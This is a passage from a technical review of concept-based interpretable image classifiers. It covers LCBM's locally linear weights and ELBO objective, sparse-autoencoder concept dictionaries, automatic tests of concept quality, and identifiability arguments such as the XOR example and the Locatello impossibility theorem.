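### What "locally linear" means

De Santis and colleagues describe the prediction as a local linear combination of concepts, so a person can redo the sum for any one image by hand, as with BotCL. In one example, LCBM correctly identified a dark-eyed junco (a small North American bird). Two concepts, one that seemed to represent the eyes and beak and another that seemed to represent the wings, together added 3.4 to the score for that species. A concept for a tree trunk was also present, but it added only 0.1.

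"Local" means that these weights apply to one image. A person could print BotCL's fixed weights as a table and use it for each new photograph. LCBM has no such table, because it calculates the weights from the embeddings. "Vehicle" could add 2 to the score for "pickup truck" in one photograph and subtract 0.5 in the next, even if the concept's value were 1 in both. Each sum would be correct, but "vehicle" would have no fixed weight towards "pickup truck" across images.

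In *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) also argue for weights that vary by input. They object to CEM's final layer because it assigns weights to the individual numbers in an embedding. A person may understand that "side effects" has a probability of 0.7, but not a vector that begins 0.2, 2.5. Their text model therefore uses the embeddings only to set one weight per concept.

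In one of their examples, a drug reviewer reports side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. A model with fixed weights treats side effects as a sign of a bad drug and wrongly predicts a negative review. The new model gives side effects a low weight in this review and "effective" a higher one, and correctly predicts a positive review. People also judge the importance of a fact from its context, so a changing weight isn't a flaw in itself.

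The explanation leaves out the reason for the weight. In the drug review, a person can read the sentence and see why side effects matter less. With a photograph, a person can see that "vehicle" had a weight of 2, but not which details in the 128 numbers produced it. SENN has a stability penalty to limit a similar problem, but LCBM's objective has no comparable term. LCBM computes each concept's weight only from that concept's embedding, but this restricts the weight only weakly because every embedding comes from the whole image.

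Weights can also be negative, which sometimes limits the effect of a mistake. LCBM classified a photograph of a turtle correctly even though a truck concept was wrongly active. That concept counted against "turtle", but concepts for reptiles and for water outweighed it.

### The three terms of the objective

LCBM's training objective extends the ELBO to pairs of an image x and a label y, which both depend on the hidden concepts z. Calculating p(x, y) exactly takes too much computation, as does calculating p(x) alone.

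The derivation starts from the divergence between the encoder's output q(z | x) and the true posterior, which takes the label into account as well:

KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x, y)) = E[log q(z | x)] − E[log p(x, y, z)] + log p(x, y)

The averages are over concept values drawn from the encoder. A divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives a lower bound:

log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(x, y, z)] − E[log q(z | x)]

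The right-hand side is the ELBO. Splitting p(x, y, z) into p(x, y | z) p(z) turns it into:

ELBO = E[log p(x, y | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The last step needs an assumption, which is that the image and the label are independent given the concepts. In other words, anyone who knows the concepts can learn nothing more about the class by looking at the image. Then p(x, y | z) equals p(x | z) p(y | z), and the objective has three terms:

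ELBO = E[log p(x | z)] + E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The assumption that the concepts contain all the image's information about the class is hard to satisfy with a short list of yes-or-no concepts. If two species differ only in bill length and no concept covers it, the image contains information about the class that the concepts lack. Embeddings make the assumption easier to satisfy because the vector for "bill" can also encode the bill's length. The encoder uses only the image, because the label isn't known when the model is in use.

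De Santis and colleagues match each of the three terms to one of their three requirements for a good concept set. The first term corresponds to representativity and, because they chose a Gaussian distribution, amounts to a penalty on squared pixel errors. The second corresponds to completeness and is an ordinary classification loss.

They pair the third term with alignment. This is the least convincing match, because the term compares the concepts' probabilities with a prior that contains no information about what people recognise. They also argue that a yes-or-no variable suits human understanding because it is a single unit of knowledge that a person can easily change. That may make a concept easier to use, but it doesn't make its content meaningful.

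### A prior for the batch instead of the image

Neural networks usually process training images in batches, and LCBM's third term depends on this. Suppose a batch has five images and only the first shows a certain concept, so the ideal probabilities are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose also that the concept's prior is 0.2, the value De Santis and colleagues use to explain the method.

If the KL term applies to each image separately, its value for the first image is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. For each of the others, it is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. The average is 0.50 nats per image. The term would be zero for an encoder that gave every image a probability of 0.2, although that encoder's output would be useless. De Santis and colleagues say that the ordinary term would force each concept to activate with 20% confidence for every image, when they want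 a clear yes or no.

Their solution is to average the probabilities over the batch before comparing them with the prior. The average of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 is 0.2, so the penalty falls from 0.50 to 0. The table compares the two calculations for this and three other sets of probabilities.

| Probabilities for the five images | Average cost per image | Cost of the batch average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
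| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.778 | 0.105 | 0.673 |

The difference in the last column has an exact meaning. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that the average KL term of any such model splits into two parts:

average of KL(q(z | xₙ) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(n; z)

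Here n is the image's index and q(z) is the encoder's output averaged over all the images. The mutual information I(n; z) measures how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the concept. In the example, someone who doesn't know which image was chosen gives the concept a 0.2 chance of being present, so their uncertainty is −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.50 nats. Knowing the image reduces this uncertainty to zero, so the mutual information is 0.50 nats, which is the amount that batch averaging removes.

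LCBM's actual objective is therefore the ELBO plus the mutual information of each concept. Adding a positive quantity to a lower bound can push it above the value it bounds, so the objective is no longer the bound in the derivation. It also no longer penalises a concept for being informative about the image, and a designer of concepts would presumably want that penalty removed.

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* shows, in theory and in experiments, that training for maximum likelihood doesn't always produce a good latent representation. A designer who cares more about the concepts than about modelling the images therefore has good reason to use an objective other than the bound.

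Batch averaging may also matter less than the example suggests. The ordinary KL term pulls probabilities towards 0.2, but the reconstruction and classification terms pull them away from it. Hoffman and Johnson trained a standard autoencoder with ten continuous latent variables on 60,000 MNIST digits, with the penalty on mutual information in place. The mutual information was still 10.82 nats out of a possible 11.00, so the penalty did little to stop the codes from identifying individual images. Binary concepts could behave differently, and De Santis and colleagues don't report results for LCBM with the per-image term.

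The batch term is zero for the first three rows of the table, so it allows confident answers but doesn't favour them, and the pressure towards a clear yes or no has to come from the rest of the objective. The term does rule out a concept that is always present, which would incur a penalty of 1.61 nats. But it doesn't penalise duplicates, because two concepts that are present in exactly the same fifth of the images each have the right average. Unlike BotCL, LCBM has no separate loss to keep concepts distinct.

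The value of the prior also favours concepts of a certain breadth. In MNIST addition, a given digit appears in about 19% of the pairs, so a prior of 0.2 suits digit concepts well. CIFAR-100's 20 broader groups each contain 5% of the images. With the same prior, a concept for one group would incur a penalty of 0.09 nats, while a concept that covered four unrelated groups would incur none. The penalty therefore falls on the concept a person would choose, though it is small enough that the other terms can outweigh it.

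A larger gap between the formula and the model is that the prior covers only the yes-or-no values, not the embeddings. De Santis and colleagues mention that the embeddings could follow Gaussian distributions, but for simplicity they let the image determine each embedding exactly. The KL divergence between a vector with no uncertainty and any continuous prior is infinite, so the third term can't include the embeddings in this form. As a result, the model has no penalty on how much information about the image the embeddings carry to the classifier and decoder. The derivation therefore fits a model with purely binary concepts better than it fits LCBM.

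### What the vectors add to reconstruction

Unlike BotCL's list of concepts, an embedding can record where a bird is sitting. Two photographs with the same concepts can therefore have different embeddings, which lets the decoder put each bird in the right place.

De Santis and colleagues measured the average squared error between the original and reconstructed pixels. Lower errors are better, and they are comparable only within a row. The skin lesion dataset has 10,015 medical photographs in four broad classes.

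| Dataset | BotCL | SENN | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| MNIST addition | 1.57 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Skin lesions | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CUB-200 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

LCBM had the lowest error on six datasets and tied with SENN on the birds. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which give the decoder far more information whenever a concept is present. They are very likely right, but the extra information makes the comparison uneven. With ten concepts, BotCL's decoder receives ten numbers and LCBM's can receive up to 1,280, while an original MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The lower error shows that the embeddings retain more of the image, but not that the concepts themselves capture its key features, since the details may be in the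 part of the vector that has nothing to do with the concept.

Even with the extra information, the decoder still struggles to produce recognisable pictures, which De Santis and colleagues list as their first limitation. The second is that someone still has to inspect the concepts. They suggest that a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, might name the concepts automatically, but this would work worst in the fields where concepts learned without labels are most useful. They have also tested LCBM only on image classification, and expect it to be difficult to extend to generative models.

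### How long the vectors need to be

De Santis and colleagues varied the length of the embeddings on two datasets. Accuracy rose with length and then levelled off, and they chose a length of 128 to balance accuracy against model size. The rise in accuracy is the most direct evidence that the vectors help with classification. LCBM was also more accurate than SENN and BotCL on every dataset except MNIST parity, the easiest, but those models differ from LCBM in many other ways.

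CEM needed much shorter vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that with 8 to 16 numbers per concept, it matched or beat an ordinary network of the same capacity on faces, and on birds with a quarter of the concept labels. With only two numbers per concept, it was less than 1.5 points behind on the birds. The two models used different data and training methods, so the vector lengths aren't strictly comparable, but the difference makes it unclear how much of a 128-number vector describes its concept.

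The experiment on LCBM's embedding length measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether longer embeddings leave the concepts just as recognisable or move more of the classification into the vectors, where people can't follow it. For Tiny ImageNet, LCBM has 30 concepts, whose embeddings contain 3,840 numbers in total. If a fifth of the concepts are present, 768 of those numbers remain, which is still more than the 512 features that a standard ResNet-18 produces for the whole image. So even with few concepts, the layer is wide enough to pass on everything the backbone has extracted.

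Research on supervised models suggests that this concern is real. Alshami and colleagues found that soft concept representations leaked more information about the class than hard ones. For CEM, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that accuracy was higher when the vectors contained more information about the class, whatever the concepts were.

Whether such information counts as leakage depends on what the concept means. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says leakage about the task occurs when a concept's representation contains more information about the class than the true concept does. If "vehicle" means only that a vehicle is present, then an embedding that records the vehicle's colour leaks whenever colour helps to identify the class. But De Santis and colleagues want the embedding to capture details such as colour. LCBM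 lacks the human labels that settle what a concept includes in a supervised model, so people have to infer the concept's meaning from example images before they can judge whether a detail belongs to it.

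## The view that the dictionary may be large if each image uses few concepts

BotCL and LCBM keep the concept set small. Other researchers let it grow to thousands of concepts and instead limit how many are active for each image. They reason that people read one explanation at a time. To learn why a classifier labelled a photograph "junkyard", someone has to read the concepts active in that photograph, such as corrosion and a tractor, and can ignore the thousands whose value is zero. A large set also reduces the need to give each concept a vector, because red sports cars and white lorries can be separate concepts.

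Many earlier models limited how many concepts had a non-zero weight for each class. This doesn't help someone reading the concepts for a single image, because with 1,000 classes nearly every concept has a non-zero weight for at least one of them. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a concept as active if its value for the image isn't zero and it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. By that count, one well-known model whose concepts are phrases written by a language model used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for each ImageNet photograph.

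### Switching phrases on and off

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, start with a list of phrases and use CLIP to score how well each one fits the image. A Bernoulli latent variable zⱼ then switches phrase j on or off before a linear layer adds up the scores:

score of class i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the CLIP similarity between the image and the phrase, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that stays the same for every image. The probability that a phrase is on comes from a separate set of learned weights vⱼ, which the model applies to CLIP's embedding e of the whole image:

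q(zⱼ = 1 | x) = sigmoid(vⱼ · e)

Training uses the relaxed samples that LCBM also uses, and an objective in the form of an ELBO:

E[log p(y | x, z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Unlike LCBM's objective, the objective used by Panousis and colleagues has no term for reconstructing the image. It also applies the KL term to each image separately rather than to the batch average. Panousis and colleagues intend the resulting pull towards the prior, and they set the prior to 0.0001 so that most phrases stay off.

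The pull toward the prior is weak because they also set β to 0.0001. A phrase that is certainly on has a divergence of log(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats, which β reduces to 0.0009. Switching it on therefore lowers the loss if it improves the log-probability of the right class by even a thousandth of a nat. An ImageNet photograph would have 0.45 active phrases on average if the phrases followed the prior, but in the trained model it has about 314.

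The table shows results with a vision transformer as CLIP's image encoder. The number of active phrases is the reported share multiplied by the length of the list.

| Dataset | Phrases | Active per image | Accuracy with switches | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 2 | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 28 | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| CUB-200 | 211 | 28 | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 176 | 52.6% | 54.4% |
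| ImageNet | 4,505 | 314 | 79.3% | 77.9% |

Removing most of the phrases raises accuracy on four of the five datasets. A likely reason is that the switches add information of their own. The model learns the weights vⱼ from class labels, and nothing in the objective ties a switch to the meaning of its phrase. The switch for "yellow head" could be on for a bird without a yellow head if that helps to identify the species.

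People supply the phrases, here from lists that a language model wrote for an earlier classifier. The "discovery" in the paper's title refers only to learning which phrases to use for each image. The model can't add a concept that the list lacks. Panousis and colleagues point out that it also can't recover a concept that CLIP misses, because a similarity of zero stays zero even when the concept's switch is on.

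*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) added a second level to the design. The upper level compares the whole image with a list of class names. The lower level cuts the image into patches, usually 16, and compares each with a list of attributes. An attribute can be active only if it belongs to an active class name, so "tusks" can be active only if "elephant" or something similar is. This raised the accuracy of the patch level from 59.6% to 73.2% on the birds and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet. But using class names as concepts comes close to assuming the answer, and some of the attributes aren't visible, such as "good companion dog" and "few major health concerns" for the Sussex spaniel.

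The bird dataset allows a direct check of whether the active attributes are present. Panousis and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes that both the model and the annotators marked as present by the number that either of them marked. Compared with the annotations for individual bird photographs, the model scored 17.6%. It would get the same score if it and the annotators each marked 30 attributes and agreed on nine (9/51). The phrases are readable, but the list of active ones describes the bird poorly. Counting agreement on absent attributes as well raises the score to 81%, but most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model could score well on this measure by marking almost nothing.

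### Concepts from a network's own features

Schrodi and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which concepts a pretrained network has learned, so they extract the concepts from the network instead of supplying a list. They collect the features A that the network produces for many images and approximate them as a product of two tables:

A ≈ U C

Each row of C is a concept, represented by a vector as long as the network's feature list. Each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts that add up to one image's features. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in C or U, so a concept can add to an image's features but never cancel part of another concept.

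To classify a new image, the model computes the cosine similarity between its features and every concept vector. It subtracts a learned offset for each concept, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. A linear layer with few non-zero weights turns the remaining values into class scores. During training, the model drops concepts at random, because early versions relied too heavily on a single concept.

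| ImageNet model | Active concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 80.9% |
| All 3,000 concepts | 3,000 | 79.8% |
| Largest 42 kept | 42 | 79.3% |
| Bernoulli switches | 1,996 | 77.4% |

Cutting the active concepts from 3,000 to 42 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, which strongly supports the view that each image needs only a few. On the birds, the model used 64 of the 200 concepts per image and reached 75.0%, against 76.7% for the original network. The Bernoulli switches of Panousis and colleagues did much worse here than in their own paper, leaving on two thirds of the ImageNet concepts and all 200 of the bird concepts. Their sparsity seems to depend heavily on the features and settings, whereas k directly sets the maximum number of active concepts.

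Schrodi and colleagues also counted how many concepts make up 95% of the total contribution to the predicted class. The average was five with the 42-concept model and nine with all 3,000 concepts active. A person who reads just the main reasons for the predicted class therefore has only four fewer concepts to read, on average, after the selection from 3,000 to 42. The selection matters more to someone who wants to know why the model didn't choose the other 999 classes.

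Some classes, including goldfish and umbrellas, typically needed only one concept. An explanation with one concept is as short as possible, but it may explain little, because the concept may just be the class itself, such as "goldfish".

In the examples given, the concepts respond to the right parts of the image. When the researchers erased the blade from a picture of a saw, the picture's similarity to the matching concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. They also inspected 100 random concepts by eye and judged that 12 mixed several meanings.

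Short explanations can be enough to repair a mistake. In one case the model labelled a loggerhead sea turtle as a volcano. Schrodi and colleagues showed GPT-4o, which handles both text and images, the picture and only the top five of the model's 3,000 concepts, and asked it which weights to change. After a search for how strongly to apply its suggestions, raising one weight for "loggerhead sea turtle" corrected the label and left overall accuracy at 79.3%.

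### Sparse autoencoders with names added afterwards

A sparse autoencoder also rewrites features as a sum of concept vectors, but it trains a small network to find the amounts. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the standard form, where x is the feature vector of an image and z is its list of concept activations:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂ z + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the vector for one concept, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations:

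‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The penalty sets most activations to zero but also shrinks the others. Suppose an image's features consist of one concept at strength 1, and the concept's vector has length 1. With λ = 0.2, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.9, so the activation is 10% too low. Keeping only the k largest activations avoids the shrinkage, but then a photograph of an empty sky gets as many concepts as one of a crowded market. Some newer models apply the limit across a batch of examples instead of to each one, so complex examples can use more concepts than simple ones.

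Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Discover-then-Name* to build DN-CBM, a classifier based on CLIP's features. They trained the autoencoder on a large general collection of unlabelled images, then used the same concepts for four classification datasets, training only a new linear layer for each. With a vision transformer, DN-CBM reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear layer on CLIP's original features. Both reached 55.1% on Places365.

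The names also come from CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. This let Rao and colleagues compare each concept's vector with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and choose the closest. The result depends on which words are available. Two concepts were named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave them different names, while removing the word for bridge produced names such as "prague" and "lisbon". An explanation for a junkyard included "toaster", apparently because of the corroded metal, so a reader who saw only the word would be misled about what the model had detected.

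Correct names let people search the dictionary for concepts that shouldn't affect the classification. Rao and colleagues tested this on a dataset where every land bird in the training photographs has a land background and every water bird has a water background. They limited the classifier to five concepts per class. Its accuracy on land birds in front of water was 71.3%, which rose to 86.6% when they kept only the concepts related to birds and fell to 28.5% when they kept only the others.

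An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to fit broad and narrow concepts into the same limited dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, address this by training dictionaries of several sizes at once. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) divide 8,192 concepts into six groups, ranging in size from 65 to 4,442 concepts. The model is trained to reconstruct the features from the first group alone, from the first two together, and so on, so the early concepts have to cover general content and later ones add detail. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a model called MSAE, which has 6,144 concepts and nested levels of 64, 128 and 256.

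CFM analyses each image patch separately, with about 12 active concepts per patch, so it can show where a concept appears without a separate heat-map method. It also finds pairs of general and specific concepts by checking how often they occur in the same patch. Suppose "sailboat" is active in three patches with strengths 2, 1 and 1, and "boat" is active in the first two. The link from "boat" to "sailboat" is then (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If this exceeds a threshold, "boat" becomes the parent of "sailboat". To name the specific concept, CFM adds the parent's vector to its own before looking for the closest text, since the specific vector may contain only what distinguishes a sailboat from other boats.

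CFM reached 78.9% on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365. Wittenmayer and colleagues then varied the size of the dictionary, using a different version of CLIP. Enlarging it from about 4,000 concepts to 16,000 raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.6% on ImageNet and from 55.5% to 56.0% on Places365. But a measure of how consistently each concept picks out similar image content fell from 0.488 to 0.418. A larger dictionary can therefore make concepts less consistent, even if each patch uses the same number of them.

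### How few is few

This view depends on each image having few enough active concepts for a person to read, and that number varies greatly between models. The figures for the three sparse autoencoders come from Alshami and colleagues.

| Model | Images | Concepts in the set | Active per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues | ImageNet | 3,000 | 42 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | CUB-200 | 200 | 64 |
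| CFM | CUB-200 | 8,192 | 95 |
| MSAE | CUB-200 | 6,144 | 256 |
| DN-CBM | CUB-200 | 6,144 | 615 |

LCBM has 112 concepts in total for the birds, fewer than DN-CBM or MSAE activates in one photograph. Those two models activate only a small percentage of their concepts at a time, but a list of 615 concepts, DN-CBM's average for a bird image, is too long to be practical to read. Only 1,257 of DN-CBM's concepts were ever active on the bird images, so each of these occurs in about half of the photographs on average, and its presence reveals little about any particular bird. For CFM, the average is 1.5% of the photographs.

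The argument can still hold if a few of the active concepts contribute most to the prediction, as they did in the model of Schrodi and colleagues. Alshami and colleagues tested whether this happens.

### Automatic tests of five models

Alshami and colleagues compared DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM with two models that don't use sparse autoencoders. SALF-CBM uses CLIP to score concepts in different regions of an image, and D-CBM groups similar segments cut out by a segmentation model. The comparison didn't include LCBM or BotCL, so it can't show whether large dictionaries have better concepts than compact sets.

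**Semantic coherence** measures whether a concept highlights similar things in different images. For each image where the concept is active, a heat map shows the evidence for it. A separate vision network, DINOv2, computes a feature vector for every point in the image, and the test averages these vectors, giving more weight to the highlighted points. The concept's coherence is the mean cosine similarity between the averaged vectors for all pairs of images. A concept that highlights beaks in every photograph should score close to 1.

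Coherence was low for all five models, and lower on two datasets of object parts than on the birds. MSAE had the highest average, though its concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent. On 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, MSAE averaged 0.35, CFM averaged 0.27, and the other three averaged between 0.16 and 0.19.

**Visual polysemanticity** means that a concept covers several visually distinct things. This test uses only the 15 images that activate the concept most strongly. It divides their feature vectors into two to six clusters and calculates how well separated the clusters are. For each image, a is the average distance to the others in its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

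silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best average silhouette reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.10 on COCO, 33% of CFM's concepts counted as polysemantic, compared with 38% of D-CBM's, 39% of MSAE's, 62% of DN-CBM's and 65% of SALF-CBM's. On the other datasets, CFM and MSAE had the lowest shares at low thresholds, including when Alshami and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with other networks. The differences mostly narrowed at higher thresholds.

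A concept can score low on this test without having a clear meaning. Fifteen photographs with nothing in common would form no distinct clusters, so the concept would not count as polysemantic. This may partly explain why the models can do well on polysemanticity and poorly on coherence. Another possible reason is that coherence covers every image where a concept is active, even weakly, while the polysemanticity test uses the images where it is strongest.

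An older test has a vision-language model describe the highlighted regions and measures how varied the descriptions are. It gave nearly the opposite ranking, with CFM and MSAE among the most polysemantic. Alshami and colleagues rejected that result partly because it contradicted the user studies published with the models. In their own comparison, the new score also matched human judgments better, but the ranking still depends heavily on which test is used.

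They also found that the sparse autoencoders' concept vectors point in different directions on average. However, this average would hardly change if some concepts were duplicates. In a dictionary of 6,144 entries, one exact copy lowers a concept's score by less than 0.0002.

**Concept deletion** tests how many concepts a prediction depends on. The utility of a concept is the average change in the score of the correct class when its value is set to zero:

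utility of concept k = average of |score with k − score without k|

The researchers ranked the concepts by utility for each class, then deleted them in that order and measured accuracy after each step. For most of the models, accuracy dropped sharply after only a few deletions. CFM declined more slowly on the bird dataset and one of the part datasets, so its predictions depend on more concepts.

This supports the claim that a person can learn the main reasons for a prediction from a short list, even if hundreds of concepts are active. But deleting the top concepts shows only that they are necessary, and a good explanation also needs them to be sufficient. If removing three concepts changes the prediction from "blackbird" to "crow", those three alone still might not have produced "blackbird".

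### The case for a set that people can inspect

Those who prefer compact sets reply that people may also want to check every concept before using a classifier. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether any concept responds to a mark left by a particular scanner. At a minute per concept, checking LCBM's 30 concepts for Tiny ImageNet would take half an hour, and checking CFM's 8,192 would take 137 hours. Rao and colleagues suggest that future dictionaries might have millions of entries, and one million would take one person about eight working years. Panousis and colleagues describe analysing thousands of concepts as arduous, which was part of their reason for switching most of them off, but this shortens the explanation of each image without reducing the number of concepts to check.

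A small set of concepts is also easier to learn. Someone who has used LCBM for a week will have seen all its concepts many times, while a user of a large dictionary keeps seeing new ones and has to trust their names. Schrodi and colleagues found that labelling concepts by hand doesn't scale, and that GPT-4o described many of them poorly, especially the more abstract ones, so people still had to review and correct the labels.

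The best answer to this objection is to discover many concepts and keep only those a task needs. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) extracts concepts from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, has a language model describe them, and discards those that the language model rates as hard to see or irrelevant. An algorithm then picks a subset whose text embeddings best reconstruct the images, and each image uses only a few of these concepts. With a large vision transformer, the model reached 84.8% accuracy on the birds and 84.5% on ImageNet, both slightly above a linear layer on CLIP's original features.

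The filtering makes the list shorter and easier to read, but it may weaken the inspection that the hospital wants. Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give low ratings to shortcuts, such as concepts that describe the background. Rao and colleagues could correct their bird classifier because its dictionary contained background concepts that people could find and remove. If a filter deletes those concepts first, combinations of the remaining ones may still carry information about the background, and an inspector would find no entry for it.

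## The view that unlabelled data cannot determine which concepts are learned

BotCL, LCBM and the sparse autoencoders differ in the number and form of their concepts, but they all rely on training to arrive at concepts that people recognise. Sceptics see no reason to expect this, because many different sets of concepts can describe the same images equally well, and nothing in the images shows which set people would use. The dispute is about identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of latent variables, apart from trivial changes such as reordering them or swapping the meanings of 0 and 1.

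### Two codes for the same drawings

A hypothetical dataset contains drawings of single objects, each red or blue and square or round. One code describes each drawing with two bits: a is 1 if the object is red, and b is 1 if it is square. A second code keeps a but replaces b with a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. The table gives both codes, with the share of each kind of drawing when a and b are independent.

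| Drawing | a | b | a XOR b | Share if a and b are fair | Share if each is 1 with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 4% |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 16% |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 16% |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 64% |

In the fair case, the second code allows the same reconstructions as the first and fits the same prior. It loses no information, because a decoder can recover b by applying XOR to a and a XOR b. Its two variables are also independent, since a XOR b is 1 for half of the red drawings and half of the blue ones. However, a person would struggle to name a concept that covers red circles and blue squares.

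There are 24 ways to assign the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the four kinds of drawing. Eight of them represent colour and shape, in either order and with either value as 1. The other 16 use XOR for one of the concepts, so a model that chose an assignment at random would find colour and shape a third of the time.

A sparse prior can rule out these 16 codes. If a and b are each 1 with probability 0.2, then a XOR b is 1 with probability 0.32, which doesn't match the prior. It is also no longer independent of a, because it is 1 for 80% of red drawings and only 20% of blue ones. With a prior of 0.2 for each concept, the penalty per image is 0.17 nats higher for the XOR code than for colour and shape. LCBM's version of the prior is less effective against these codes, because it only compares each concept's batch average with 0.2. It penalises an average of 0.32 by 0.04 nats and doesn't penalise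 the dependence between the concepts.

Even the full prior is not enough when there are three concepts. Suppose the objects can also be striped, again with probability 0.2. The probability of a pattern then depends only on how many concepts are present, so a code can swap patterns that have the same number of concepts and still fit the prior. For example, it could describe striped squares as "red and square", red striped circles as "square and striped", and plain red squares as "red and striped", while describing every other drawing correctly. Of the 36 codes that fit the prior exactly, only six are reorderings of the human one.

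The classifier can also rule out some codes. If the class is "square", a linear layer can read it directly from b, but no fixed weights can calculate it from a and a XOR b. If the class is "red or square but not both", the same argument rules out the human code instead. A linear classifier therefore favours concepts that make the classes easy to calculate as weighted sums, and these match the concepts people use only for some choices of classes. LCBM's restriction is even looser, since its weights vary from image to image.

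### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that continuous latent variables have the same problem. A representation is disentangled if each learned variable responds to only one of the factors that produced the image, such as an object's size. The theorem starts from two or more independent latent variables with a density:

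p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

It states that infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though every variable in f(z) depends on every variable in z.

The simplest case is two independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve. If z₁ is brightness and z₂ is size, each new variable is a mixture of both. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images, so no number of images can show which pair of variables is the original. Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem also covers distributions that change shape when rotated, such as uniform ones, although the functions are then more complicated.

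The theorem assumes that the latent variables have a density, which excludes binary variables. It also assumes that the model learns from images alone, without class labels, and that the decoder can be any function. LCBM has binary concepts and class labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. However, the XOR example shows that binary concepts don't remove the problem.

Locatello and colleagues note that real images may have structure that a suitable model can exploit, so learning disentangled variables may be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally reach the disentangled solution. But the theorem means that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and researchers should state them.

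### Whose concepts they have to match

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) applied the theorem to concept-based classifiers. It defines a concept as interpretable if it is aligned with a factor that people understand. Alignment has two conditions: the concept must depend on only one factor, and it must always rise or always fall as that factor increases. A concept that is active for small and large objects but not for medium ones depends only on size, so it meets the first condition but not the second. When the factor has only two values, the second condition adds almost nothing, because any concept that distinguishes them must either rise or fall from one to the other. The main danger is then that a concept mixes several factors, as in the XOR code.

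Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment is impossible without supervision, and name SENN as a model with this limitation. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because SENN also learns from class labels. Their model, GlanceNets, combines reconstruction, classification and a prior in an ELBO, as LCBM does, but adds human labels for some of the concepts. They cite evidence that labelling a small percentage of the images can be enough.

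A year later, the same three researchers made a more fundamental objection in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023). They point out that the factors that produce an image may not be the concepts a person uses to describe it. A ripe apple looks the way it does because of biological processes that most people know nothing about, while "redness" is a concept that suits human observers. People also differ in the concepts they use. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A model could therefore recover the true causes of its images perfectly and still be hard to understand.

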